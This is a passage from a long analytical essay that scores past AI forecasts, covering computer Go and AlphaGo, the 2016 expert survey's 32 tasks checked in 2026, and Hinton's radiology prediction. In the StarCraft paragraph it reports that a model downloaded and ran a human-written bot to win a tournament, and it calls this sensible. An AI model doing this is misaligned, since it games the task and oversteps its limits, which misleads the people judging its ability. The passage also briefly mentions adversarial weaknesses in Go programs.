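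The program Zen19 played against people on an internet server called KGS. Its rank rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012, according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. In a 2013 report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace found that several other records of computer Go also showed gains of around one stone a year. On the conversion above, Zen19 was about four stones from the top in mid-2012. Allowing up to five stones gives:

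Date = 2012.5 + gap ÷ yearly gain = 2012.5 + (4 to 5) ÷ 1 = 2016.5 to 2017.5

A match that March supports this estimate of the gap. Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a professional of the top rank, with a five-stone handicap and then with four stones, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones* (2012). But the match was only two games, and Takemiya, at 61, was past his best.

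The result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. At Zen19's pace of four ranks in three years, a four-stone gap would have closed by mid-2015. If the gap was six stones and programs gained only 0.8 stones a year, it would have closed in 2020. A forecaster in 2012 would have had to assume a gap of more than eleven stones, or a yearly gain of less than half a stone, to arrive at 2024.

### Objections to the trend

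Someone looking back can choose the program, server and starting year that give the right answer. Yamashita and Bostrom both extended the trend before the event, and their dates were nine years apart. Bostrom started from a program at about 6 dan, which was three stones from the top on the conversion above. He may have counted each professional rank as a full step, which would make the distance about nine steps.

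The ratings were also poor, because computer-go.info combined several national and internet rating systems that differ considerably. Progress was uneven. In a yearly challenge that ran until 2000, programs received large handicaps against young trainee professionals. Grace found that the record fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year but did not change during another three years.

After 2012 progress slowed again. In 2014, three Go researchers noted the slowdown in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, although one of them, Jonathan Schaeffer, thought a computer might soon beat the top players. At a 2015 event, professionals still gave Zen four stones, the handicap with which it had beaten Takemiya three years earlier, and Zen won only one of its four games (Martin, 2015). Repeating the calculation then, with four stones to go at one stone a year, would have given 2019.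 Using the rate since 2012 might have given no date at all. Coulom's forecast of ten years looks much more reasonable against this record than against the one from 2009 to 2012.

*CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots ratings from a server on which Go programs play one another. The ratings rose slowly until 2012 and jumped in 2016 with the arrival of deep learning. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so the graph can't show when the faster progress began.

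The trend also did not account for new methods and a sudden increase in effort. Earlier programs played out many random games from a position, counted the wins and spent more time on the promising moves. DeepMind kept this search and added two neural networks, which are systems that learn patterns from examples. According to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*, one network learned from more than 30 million moves by human experts, and both improved as the program played thousands of games against itself. The programmers did not need experts to put their knowledge into words, although Levy had assumed they would.

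A team of 15 to 20 people built AlphaGo, while individuals, pairs or small university groups had written most of its rivals. At one event in November 2014, programs ran on two-core laptops. A year later, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Brundage pointed out that on 48 processors and one graphics chip, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Herbert Simon had blamed his mistaken chess forecast on the lack of an expected increase in effort. A trend based on hobbyists' Go programs could not have predicted the increase in effort that produced AlphaGo.

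### How big a surprise was it?

The date should have caused only mild surprise, since it was close to the 2012 trend and about three years ahead of the updated one. The size of the jump was more remarkable. In the same year that professionals were giving Zen a four-stone handicap, AlphaGo won all five formal games against a professional with no handicap. David Fotland, who had written a prize-winning Go program, called the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

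Other programs were improving in the same way, though. Facebook's program gained two or three ranks within months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its programmer had added neural networks. Zen had therefore gained two ranks in three and a half years, and at that rate would have gained the last two by mid-2019. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016), Bostrom called AlphaGo's technology "very much continuous" with the work of the previous several years.

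Even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Fotland and Schaeffer expected Lee to beat it. They had some reason to, since Fan held only the second professional rank, more than two stones below Lee, and had won two of his five informal games against AlphaGo. Brundage instead extrapolated from how AlphaGo's rating rose with computing power. He found that more thinking time alone might bring it to Lee's level, and gave it "a very good chance" of winning.

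### What the matches did and did not show

The journalist who interviewed Hut wrote in 1997 that victory over a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence, but no longer thought so by 2016. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gave specific reasons for this change of view, which could otherwise look like changing the test once AI had passed it. AlphaGo could not play even a similar game with different rules, and it learned from millions of examples, whereas people seem to need only a few. The 2016 survey of AI researchers had a separate milestone for learning Go from as few games as a human plays.

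AlphaGo disproved the argument that a machine cannot learn a skill that experts cannot explain. That matters for any job that relies on trained intuition. But DeepMind had a huge archive of expert moves and the usual advantages of a bounded task, and few employers have both.

Researchers later found that Go programs far stronger than any human in ordinary play could still lose to unusual play that a competent amateur would handle. A high rating shows how a program does against typical opponents, but it is much weaker evidence of how the program will do against someone looking for its mistakes. A program that approves payments, for example, would attract people searching for such weaknesses.

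### Professional players after AlphaGo

Lee retired in 2019, saying that even the best human player could no longer be the best at Go. But professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared, according to *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, PNAS, 2023), which used a strong program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Players also tried more moves that nobody had recorded before, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Because the study used a program to rate the moves, players who had learned to imitate programs would score well, so part of the gain may be copying.

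The essayist Karlsson notes that the improvement came about 18 months after AlphaGo and coincided with the release of Leela Zero, an open-source program. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so players could study only the games it published, but they could test any position on Leela Zero. When professionals got a strong program of their own was therefore a better guide to changes in their work than when AlphaGo beat Lee.

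Playing better moves does not guarantee professionals a higher income. The top players still have sponsors and spectators, as top chess players do. Those who teach for a living have income more at risk, because a free program can now show an amateur where a game went wrong more accurately than any human teacher can.

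## The 2016 survey of AI researchers: 32 tasks and a ten-year check

Seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a team from Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts, a small organisation that studies AI forecasts, began asking machine-learning researchers when computers would master 32 other tasks. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the results. Unlike most of the Go forecasts, which came from whichever expert a journalist happened to ask, the survey had a defined population, fixed questions and a written description of each task, so anyone can check its forecasts.

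The researchers who replied were slightly more junior than those who didn't, with an average of 8.6 years in the field compared with 11.1, and had fewer citations. This probably had little effect on the results, because neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates people gave for human-level AI. Forecasts varied greatly with where researchers had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74, so a different mix of countries would have changed the survey's overall forecast.

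Each researcher saw four of the tasks, chosen at random, so between 24 and 52 people answered about each one. Half of the sample gave the number of years until the task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that a top lab could manage the task within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to.

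Under this definition, the forecast doesn't depend on which tasks are commercially fashionable, but it is almost impossible to prove that a task wasn't feasible by the forecast date. A working system shows that the task was feasible, while the lack of one may only mean that no well-funded lab tried to build it.

To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues drew a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year the average reached 50%. By this measure, the researchers expected 20 of the 32 tasks to be feasible within ten years. Every curve eventually climbs to 100%, so the method cannot represent someone who thinks a task will never be done. The raw medians are easier to check. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists them separately for the two halves of the sample.

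### Two wordings, two answers

The most ambitious question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 40 years when researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, but when they were asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median was 30% instead of the 50% that would have been consistent.

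Some of the smaller tasks show the same gap. Researchers who named a year thought AI had an even chance of writing a song good enough for the American Top 40 within ten years, while those who gave a probability put it at 27.5%. For a high-school history essay, the first group thought AI had an even chance within seven years, while the second gave it a 25% chance within ten. But Levermore (2023), who scored the survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, compared ten tasks and found that asking for a probability produced a later forecast for five, the same forecast for three and an earlier one for two.

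Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had a much bigger effect. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, which they called the full automation of labour. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 122 years, against 45 years for every *task*. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within twenty years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations.

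The order of the questions about occupations may explain part of the gap. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an existing job that they thought would be among the last to be automated, and finally gave a date for all jobs. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate are likely to name a distant year. Even so, the median was 100 years for that late job and 90 for all jobs, which is also impossible if taken literally, because all jobs include the late one. Some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

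The researchers seem to have worked out their answers on the spot rather than reporting settled views. Averaging hundreds of such answers reduces random error but doesn't remove the effect of how the question was asked. A reader who sees only one of the two estimates, 45 years or 122, can't tell that the same survey also produced the other.

### The first scores

In February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, Levermore checked all 32 tasks, using only the answers given as years. To allow for the definition of "feasible", he took the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey and asked whether anyone had publicly achieved the task within the following year. He judged that 10 tasks had been achieved (plausible range 7 to 15) and that the researchers had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21.

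He also tried moving all the forecasts later or earlier. The researchers' score would have been 0.27 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well. They had underestimated progress in writing and coding and overestimated it in games and robotics.

The blogger Scott Alexander made his own count from the same medians in *Through a Glass Darkly*. He judged that AI had achieved 11 tasks, and that the researchers had dated six too early and six too late. The outcome fell outside their 90% range only once, on Angry Birds, a video game in which players launch birds from a slingshot at pigs. He called the overall result "just right" and was particularly impressed that the researchers had predicted competent history essays for 2023, though Levermore had judged that the essays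 were not yet good enough.

The even split is less reassuring than it looks. In Alexander's own table, at least seven tasks had arrived late or were overdue. More importantly, about half of the tasks had a median date of 2026, so in 2023 they could be early or still pending, but not late. Nobody could tell until 2026 whether the researchers had been too optimistic about those tasks.

### How good is 0.21?

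A score of 0.21 beats the 0.25 that anyone can get by giving every task 50%. But someone could do about as well as the researchers without knowing anything about the individual tasks, if they guessed correctly that about a third would be met. Giving every task 10/32, or 31%, scores 0.215.

That comparison is slightly unfair, because nobody knew in 2016 that the figure would be 10 out of 32. But the exact number hardly matters, since any constant forecast between 25% and 40% would have scored between 0.215 and 0.223.

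Levermore's rounding also affects the result. Where the date fell between two of the researchers' answers, he used the lower probability. The median researcher gave Angry Birds a 50% chance within four years and a 90% chance within six, so Levermore counted the forecast for five and a half years as 50%. A straight line between the two points gives a much more confident forecast:

50% + 40% × (5.5 − 4) ÷ (6 − 4) = 80%

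No program had beaten the best players, so the penalty rises from 0.25 to 0.64. But for tasks that were met, rounding down had made the researchers' score worse. Levermore counted their forecast for Python code as 10%, but straight-line interpolation gives 24%. The two effects almost cancel. The score for all 32 tasks becomes 0.216, and the forecasts imply that about 9.2 tasks would be met.

| Forecast for the 32 tasks | Brier score |
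|---|---|
| Researchers, with Levermore's rounding | 0.21 |
| Researchers, with straight lines between their answers | 0.22 |
| 10/32 for every task | 0.21 |
| 50% for every task | 0.25 |
| Researchers' forecasts shuffled among the tasks (average) | 0.27 |
| No change (0% for every task) | 0.31 |

The row for shuffled forecasts tests whether the researchers knew *which* tasks would come first. Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks once and got 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. The researchers did better than that average, so they had some idea of the order. They lost the advantage by being too sure that the tasks they thought distant would not be met in time. After rounding, 24 tasks had a forecast of 10%, and six of them were met.

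The small differences in the table depend on disputed rulings. If Levermore had agreed with Alexander about history essays, the researchers' score would have been 0.24, and the constant forecast, which would then have been 11/32, would have beaten them with 0.23. On this evidence, the researchers were good at predicting how many tasks would be met but only a little better than chance at predicting which ones.

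### What happened when researchers were asked again

For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed researchers in late 2019. They removed the biggest obstacle to scoring by asking when a task would be "achieved and made public" instead of when it would be feasible. They also loosened the definition of human-level AI to machines that do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The forecasts came from 296 researchers, plus 49 people who had answered in 2016.

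The forecast dates moved earlier for 13 of the 18 repeated tasks. The new wording alone should have made them later, since nobody can achieve a task before it is feasible. The date for writing a *New York Times* bestseller went from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier.

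Zhang and colleagues also checked the 2016 forecasts, and their figures are very different from Levermore's. They calculated that the researchers had expected about four tasks to be met by the start of 2022, and they counted two as met, poker and a set of Atari video games. The figures differ partly because Levermore checked later and so included systems released during 2022. They and Levermore also calculated the forecast dates differently. For Atari, Levermore used the raw median, which is 2026, while the curve they fitted reaches 50% in late 2033. Levermore also rejected the Atari result that Zhang and colleagues accepted.

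In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts asked a new sample almost exactly the original questions for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and received 738 responses, a rate of 17%. It kept all the old tasks, including some that AI had arguably done already. The program Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents predicted that a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker would arrive in 2027. They predicted that AI would write simple Python programs in 2025, a milestone Alexander dates to 2021.

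One could excuse this as a trick question, since few people expect a survey question about something that has already happened. Alexander found a better test in ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The judges he relied on ruled that it met five more of the tasks, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Across all the tasks, he found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order the researchers predicted and the actual order.

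Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten for a task of medium difficulty, and would give the same number whenever someone asked. If so, the predicted dates should have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas they should not have moved if the researchers had a firm view of when AI would be able to do each task. The predicted date for the median task moved three years later. The apparent success of the 2016 forecasts therefore looks partly like luck, because "about six years" happened to be right for several tasks in 2016 but was badly wrong as an answer in 2022.

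The 2022 group did, however, move the forecast for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027, and the forecast for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Both changes were in the right direction, and the new Putnam date was nearly correct.

ChatGPT then changed many researchers' forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed researchers in October 2023, recruiting from six publication venues instead of two and offering $50 for a response. It received 2,778 responses, from 15% of those contacted. The forecast date for HLMI had moved from 2060 to 2047 in fourteen months, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. But the dates for the 32 original tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

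The wording of the question still affected forecasts in 2023. Respondents who named a year put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, one of the new tasks, but AI systems were solving such problems within about three years.

### Twelve tasks in late 2026

The ten-year period ended in mid-2026. Half of the original sample gave a probability for exactly that date, so their answers can be used without rounding or linear interpolation. The table compares those answers with the current status of twelve of the 32 tasks. "Disputed" means that whether AI has achieved the task depends on how the task is interpreted.

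| Task | Year given for a 50% chance | Chance given for 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 2020 | 90% | Unmet |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 2021 | 70% | Unmet |
| Outplay professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 50% | Disputed |
| Match a novice at a random computer game within ten minutes | 2026 | 25% | Unmet |
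| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 70% | Met |
| Beat the best Go players after as few games as they have played | about 2025 | 10% | Unmet |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | about 2022 | 55% | Unmet |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2026 | 50% | Met |
| Write a high-grade history essay for school | 2023 | 25% | Met |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 50% | Met |
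| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 5% | Met |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 5% | Met |

The poker program Pluribus appeared in the year the median researcher had named, making poker the survey's most accurate forecast. The Atari result is harder to judge. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on a standard set of 57 games. Zhang and colleagues counted this as meeting the milestone, but the task was worded as "all Atari games", and the console had hundreds. A lab that could master 57 varied games could probably have managed the rest within a year, which would be enough under the 2016 definition.

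**StarCraft.** DeepMind came close in 2019, when its program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, though not above the very best. AlphaStar also received game information through a special interface, whereas the task calls for video of the screen. DeepMind then moved on to other projects. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026), OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra downloaded and ran a leading human-written program during an October 2026 tournament for StarCraft: Brood War, the predecessor of StarCraft 2. This is no evidence that the model itself could beat a champion, though it may have been a sensible way to win.

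**Angry Birds.** The researchers were more confident about this game than about any other task on the list, and in 2022 respondents again expected it to be the first task AI would achieve. Programs compete at the game in a yearly contest, and the 2019 winners thought it would still take some time to beat human champions, according to the University of Bamberg's *BamBirds win AI Birds Challenge!*. Three years later the organisers wrote that no agent came close to good human players and that no deep-learning agent had even reached the semi-finals, as quoted in the blog post *Angry AI Birds* (2022). The game was still hard enough in 2025 that *DeepPHY* (2025), a test of physical reasoning for models that work from images, included 34 of its levels.

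The failures of the teams that tried to win this contest are some evidence that the task is hard. A player has only a few shots, each one changes the pile of blocks for the next, and the level is new, so a program can't rely on having practised it. A lab with AlphaStar's budget may still have been able to win years ago, and if so, the forecast was right under the survey's definition.

**Unfamiliar games.** The task about a random computer game is meant to test the same difficulty. According to Rzeczpospolita's *AI nie jest niepokonana. W tych grach ludzie wciąż wygrywają*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues argue that people still learn a game they have never seen much faster than the most advanced models. The "novice" level is lower than it sounds. In *Reason to Play* (2026), which compares reasoning models with people on twelve simple games, the human players solved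 75% of the levels they attempted, and only 49% in the hardest game.

Researchers have since started to use a tougher standard. For *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), between 21 and 30 college students played each unfamiliar game without AI tools or code, with bonuses for the highest scores. The benchmark compares models with the top one, three and five players. A model could fall short of those players and still match the ordinary beginner in the 2016 question, so this task may be closer to being achieved than these comparisons suggest.

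**Go from few games.** Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program that learned without human examples, needed 4.9 million games to overtake the version that beat him, roughly a hundred times as many. Labs had little reason to bring that number down to a human level, because a computer can easily play millions of games. The half of the sample that named a year expected success by about 2025, while the half that gave a probability put it at only 10% by 2026.

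The laundry task requires a robot to fold clothes as well and as fast as the median employee in a clothes shop. In October 2024, Physical Intelligence published videos of a robot emptying a dryer and folding the clothes, but it worked at its own pace, so the videos don't show that it meets that standard.

**Python, essays and translation.** The Python task looks easy by the standards of 2026. In July of that year, an OpenAI system solved all five problems and beat every human finalist in an exhibition at one of the world's hardest programming contests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. A strict reader could still object that language models have seen many sorting programs in training, while the task allowed the system only a definition of a sorted list and some examples.

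There is also less dispute now about essays. In 2024 psychologists at the University of Reading secretly submitted AI-written answers to the university's examinations. Markers failed to notice 94% of them and gave them higher grades on average than real students received. AI that can do this should easily manage a school essay on the whaling industry. Whether AI has met the translation milestone is a matter of judgement, because the task requires translating most types of text as well as a fluent person with no training as a translator. Current chatbots reach that level in widely spoken languages, although a good amateur may still catch an idiom that they miss.

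The largest errors were in mathematics, where both forecasts were too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student got 90. The median researcher had expected this in 2051. AI systems were also proving research theorems by 2026, forty years before the median date of 2066. That task also requires the machine to think up the theorems, and to do so routinely, so a strict judge might withhold full credit for another year or two, but this would barely reduce the error.

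### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

The probabilities in the table add up to about five tasks expected by 2026. Six were met, or seven with Atari, so the total was again nearly right. But the Brier score for the twelve forecasts is 0.41, far worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every task. The two mathematics tasks account for more than a third of the score, and Angry Birds for another sixth. The Atari dispute doesn't affect the score, because the forecast was 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the task was met.

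The forecasts still score poorly under more generous rulings. If Angry Birds and StarCraft count as feasible because a rich lab could have managed them, the score is 0.31. If only the theorem task moves to unmet, it is 0.33. The researchers who named years did no better, scoring about 0.45 when their answers are joined by straight lines, so the ten-year check gives no reason to prefer that wording of the question.

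These twelve tasks are not a fair sample of the 32, because they include the most surprising successes and failures. Several of the others, such as reading a text aloud, had forecasts of 50%, which can't produce a large penalty either way, so the score for the whole list would probably be lower. The pattern of the errors is more useful than the score. The researchers' forecasts were too early for games and laundry, and too late for essays and mathematics.

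The timing of the survey may explain some of this. In the spring of 2016, the most impressive AI systems were game players that learned from millions of attempts, and it was natural to expect more of the same. Most of the later surprises came from language models built on a design that researchers published only in 2017. Money also mattered, because a company can sell a system that writes and calculates, while few customers would pay for one that excels at Angry Birds. Respondents were supposed to ignore what labs would choose to do, but those choices largely determined which tasks anyone could later mark as met.

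### Truck drivers, shop staff and surgeons

Grace and colleagues also reported forecasts for whole occupations, giving a 50% chance that machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people by 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for shop salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. None of these dates has passed, so it is too early to call any of them wrong.

The truck forecast is nearly due. Among researchers who gave probabilities, the median chance was 50% by 2026 and 75% by 2036. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. Motorway driving in good weather is the most constrained part of the job. Drivers also enter cramped loading yards, secure the load, inspect the vehicle and deal with breakdowns at night. A machine that handles only the motorway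 could take over many hours of paid driving, but it wouldn't meet the survey's definition, which covers the whole occupation.

Shop sales have been automated less than the forecast implied. The median researcher who named a year gave them a 10% chance of being automatable by 2021 and a 50% chance by about 2030. Self-service tills are common, but they mostly pass the scanning to the customer, so they don't show that a machine can do the work unaided. In 2024 Amazon removed its checkout-free shopping system from its large American grocery stores. Chatbots can advise customers about products such as washing machines, but work involving shelves, fitting rooms and returned goods needs a capable robot.

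The surveyed researchers expected surgery to take much longer, with a median chance of 5% by 2026, and that caution looks reasonable so far. In July 2025 a team at Johns Hopkins University described a robot that performed one stage of gallbladder removal without help on eight organs taken from pigs. It succeeded every time but was slower than a surgeon. A living patient bleeds, breathes and may have unusual anatomy, and a surgeon must also decide whether to operate at all. The respondents' dates for all three occupations depended on how much of the job they pictured, and the survey gave them only the job title.

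## Radiology: a forecast about reading images and the job it was applied to

A few months after the 2016 survey, Geoffrey Hinton made a forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. It became the best-known forecast about AI and a single occupation. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, was a pioneer of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he made the remark at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence.

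*Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a teaching website about MRI scans, quotes the forecast most fully. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He added that it might take ten years, but there were already plenty of radiologists.

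The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and found the argument compelling at the time. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and didn't object. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton instead recalled the occasion as a hospital lecture and said he hadn't thought of it as a public statement. He probably made the prediction twice, since he told the conference that a hospital audience had not liked the idea.

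Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which concerned his own field, from his advice on training radiologists, which depended on much that he didn't know. The prediction combines a claim about accuracy with a date. Hinton didn't say whether "do better than radiologists" meant spotting one disease on one kind of scan or reading everything that arrives in a hospital in a day.

### Accuracy on a single question

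Hinton's optimism had some basis. A neural network at Stanford had sorted photographs of skin growths into three categories with 72% accuracy, compared with 66% for two dermatologists. But radiologists had also seen an earlier kind of software fail. A 2007 study found that after clinics adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms (breast X-rays), biopsies rose sharply and detection of small invasive cancers fell. Both results appear in a *New Yorker* article that radiologists discussed at length in the online forum thread *Interesting New Yorker article about Deep-Learning, Medicine and Radiology* (IDWick, 2017).

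In November 2017 another Stanford team announced CheXNet, a network that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. On 420 test images it scored 0.435 on a measure that combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct, while four radiologists averaged 0.387. The team had no independent proof of which patients had pneumonia, so it scored each reader against the opinions of the others. The radiologists also saw only a single frontal image, without the patient's history or earlier scans.

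Much better evidence now comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of these mammograms needed only one reader. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and the detection figures come from the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

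| MASAI result | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading. The cancers that appear between screenings matter because a program could raise the detection figure just by finding growths that would never have caused harm. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of these cancers in the AI group. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the comparison group, with a plausible range from 0.65 to 1.18. AI support met the 20% limit, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduces such cancers, because the range includes 1, which would mean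 no difference.

Results from ordinary clinics support the same conclusion. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The radiologists could choose when to use the AI, so the comparison is weaker than MASAI's.

MASAI compared one or two radiologists plus AI with two radiologists, so it can't show whether AI reads better than a person. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, offers a more direct comparison. Two radiologists and an AI assessed the same women's mammograms, and the AI alone led to 0.98 times as many cancer detections as the two radiologists together (plausible range 0.93 to 1.04). Google researchers had already reported in January 2020 that their system made fewer errors than the original readers on a set of old mammograms. If Hinton's forecast was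 about a single, well-defined question, his five years were about right.

### Accuracy on everything else

Breast screening is close to a bounded task, since it involves one organ, standard views and one main question. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose AI models, radiologists and trainees on 50 difficult cases from across the body. For each case, they saw an image and had to name the single most specific diagnosis. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees 45%, while the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 30%. The cases were harder than those in a normal day's work but also more clear-cut, because the team left out any that needed other tests or had several plausible answers.

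The gap narrowed quickly. GPT-5 was tested in August 2025. In November, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 51% on the same cases and averaged 57% over three runs with a different setting, as the team reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025).

In a second version in 2026, with 200 cases and 16 models, readers also stated how confident they were. A confident correct answer earns full marks, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. At 10 points a case, a reader who is confidently right on 120 cases and confidently wrong on 80 scores 400. If the same reader answered "I don't know" on 60 of those 80, the score would be 1,000. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident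 even when they're wrong*. On plain accuracy, Gemini 3 Pro almost matched the radiologists. Confident errors matter most if AI is to work alone, because nobody would be there to catch them.

High scores can also mislead. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found that some models can answer questions about a chest X-ray without using the image. One model answered 69% correctly, within the range of three human readers (59% to 81%), but similar accuracy doesn't prove that it used the same evidence they did.

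Companies report stronger results from systems built for radiology. In a November 2026 press release, *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency*, Mosaic Clinical Technologies describes running its models on 237,905 old scans that radiologists had read unaided. Across 50 conditions, the models added about 40% more findings that expert reviewers confirmed. That figure includes what the AI caught and the radiologist missed, but not what the radiologist caught and the AI missed. A second human reader would also have caught some findings that the first missed. More relevantly, the company reports that AI drafts had no more clinically significant errors than the radiologists' own reports, though it calls those data preliminary.

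On the broad reading, Hinton's five-year date failed badly. At ten years, radiologists were still ahead on the hardest independent test, though their lead was much smaller than a year earlier. If "completely obvious" means a probability of 95%, his five-year forecast has a Brier score of 0.0025 on the narrow reading and 0.90 on the broad one. Deep learning has also not met a harder test proposed by a commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?*, that it should be able to replace radiologists completely by November 2026, legal requirements aside.

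### Ten years of the radiology job market

Employers in the United States are short of radiologists. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes. Average income was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so the increase after inflation was closer to a tenth. In *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a higher 2025 average of $571,000.

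*Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. The clinic may have attracted staff from other hospitals because it is famous, but national projections also show growth. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to rise by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

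Some of the evidence in circulation is about radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners, whereas Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret the images. O'Donnell and Jones (2026) write in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than a labour market of its size would normally have. That shortage is weak evidence of whether AI can interpret the images.

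Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse. American radiologists train for about five years after medical school, so if programmes had stopped admitting people in 2017, the last class would have finished around 2021. By 2026 the country would have been five classes short, a loss of 5,000 to 6,000 doctors, or roughly one in seven of its radiologists. Hospitals could not fill their posts even with those classes, though Hinton had said there were already plenty of radiologists.

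### From a good reading to a lost job

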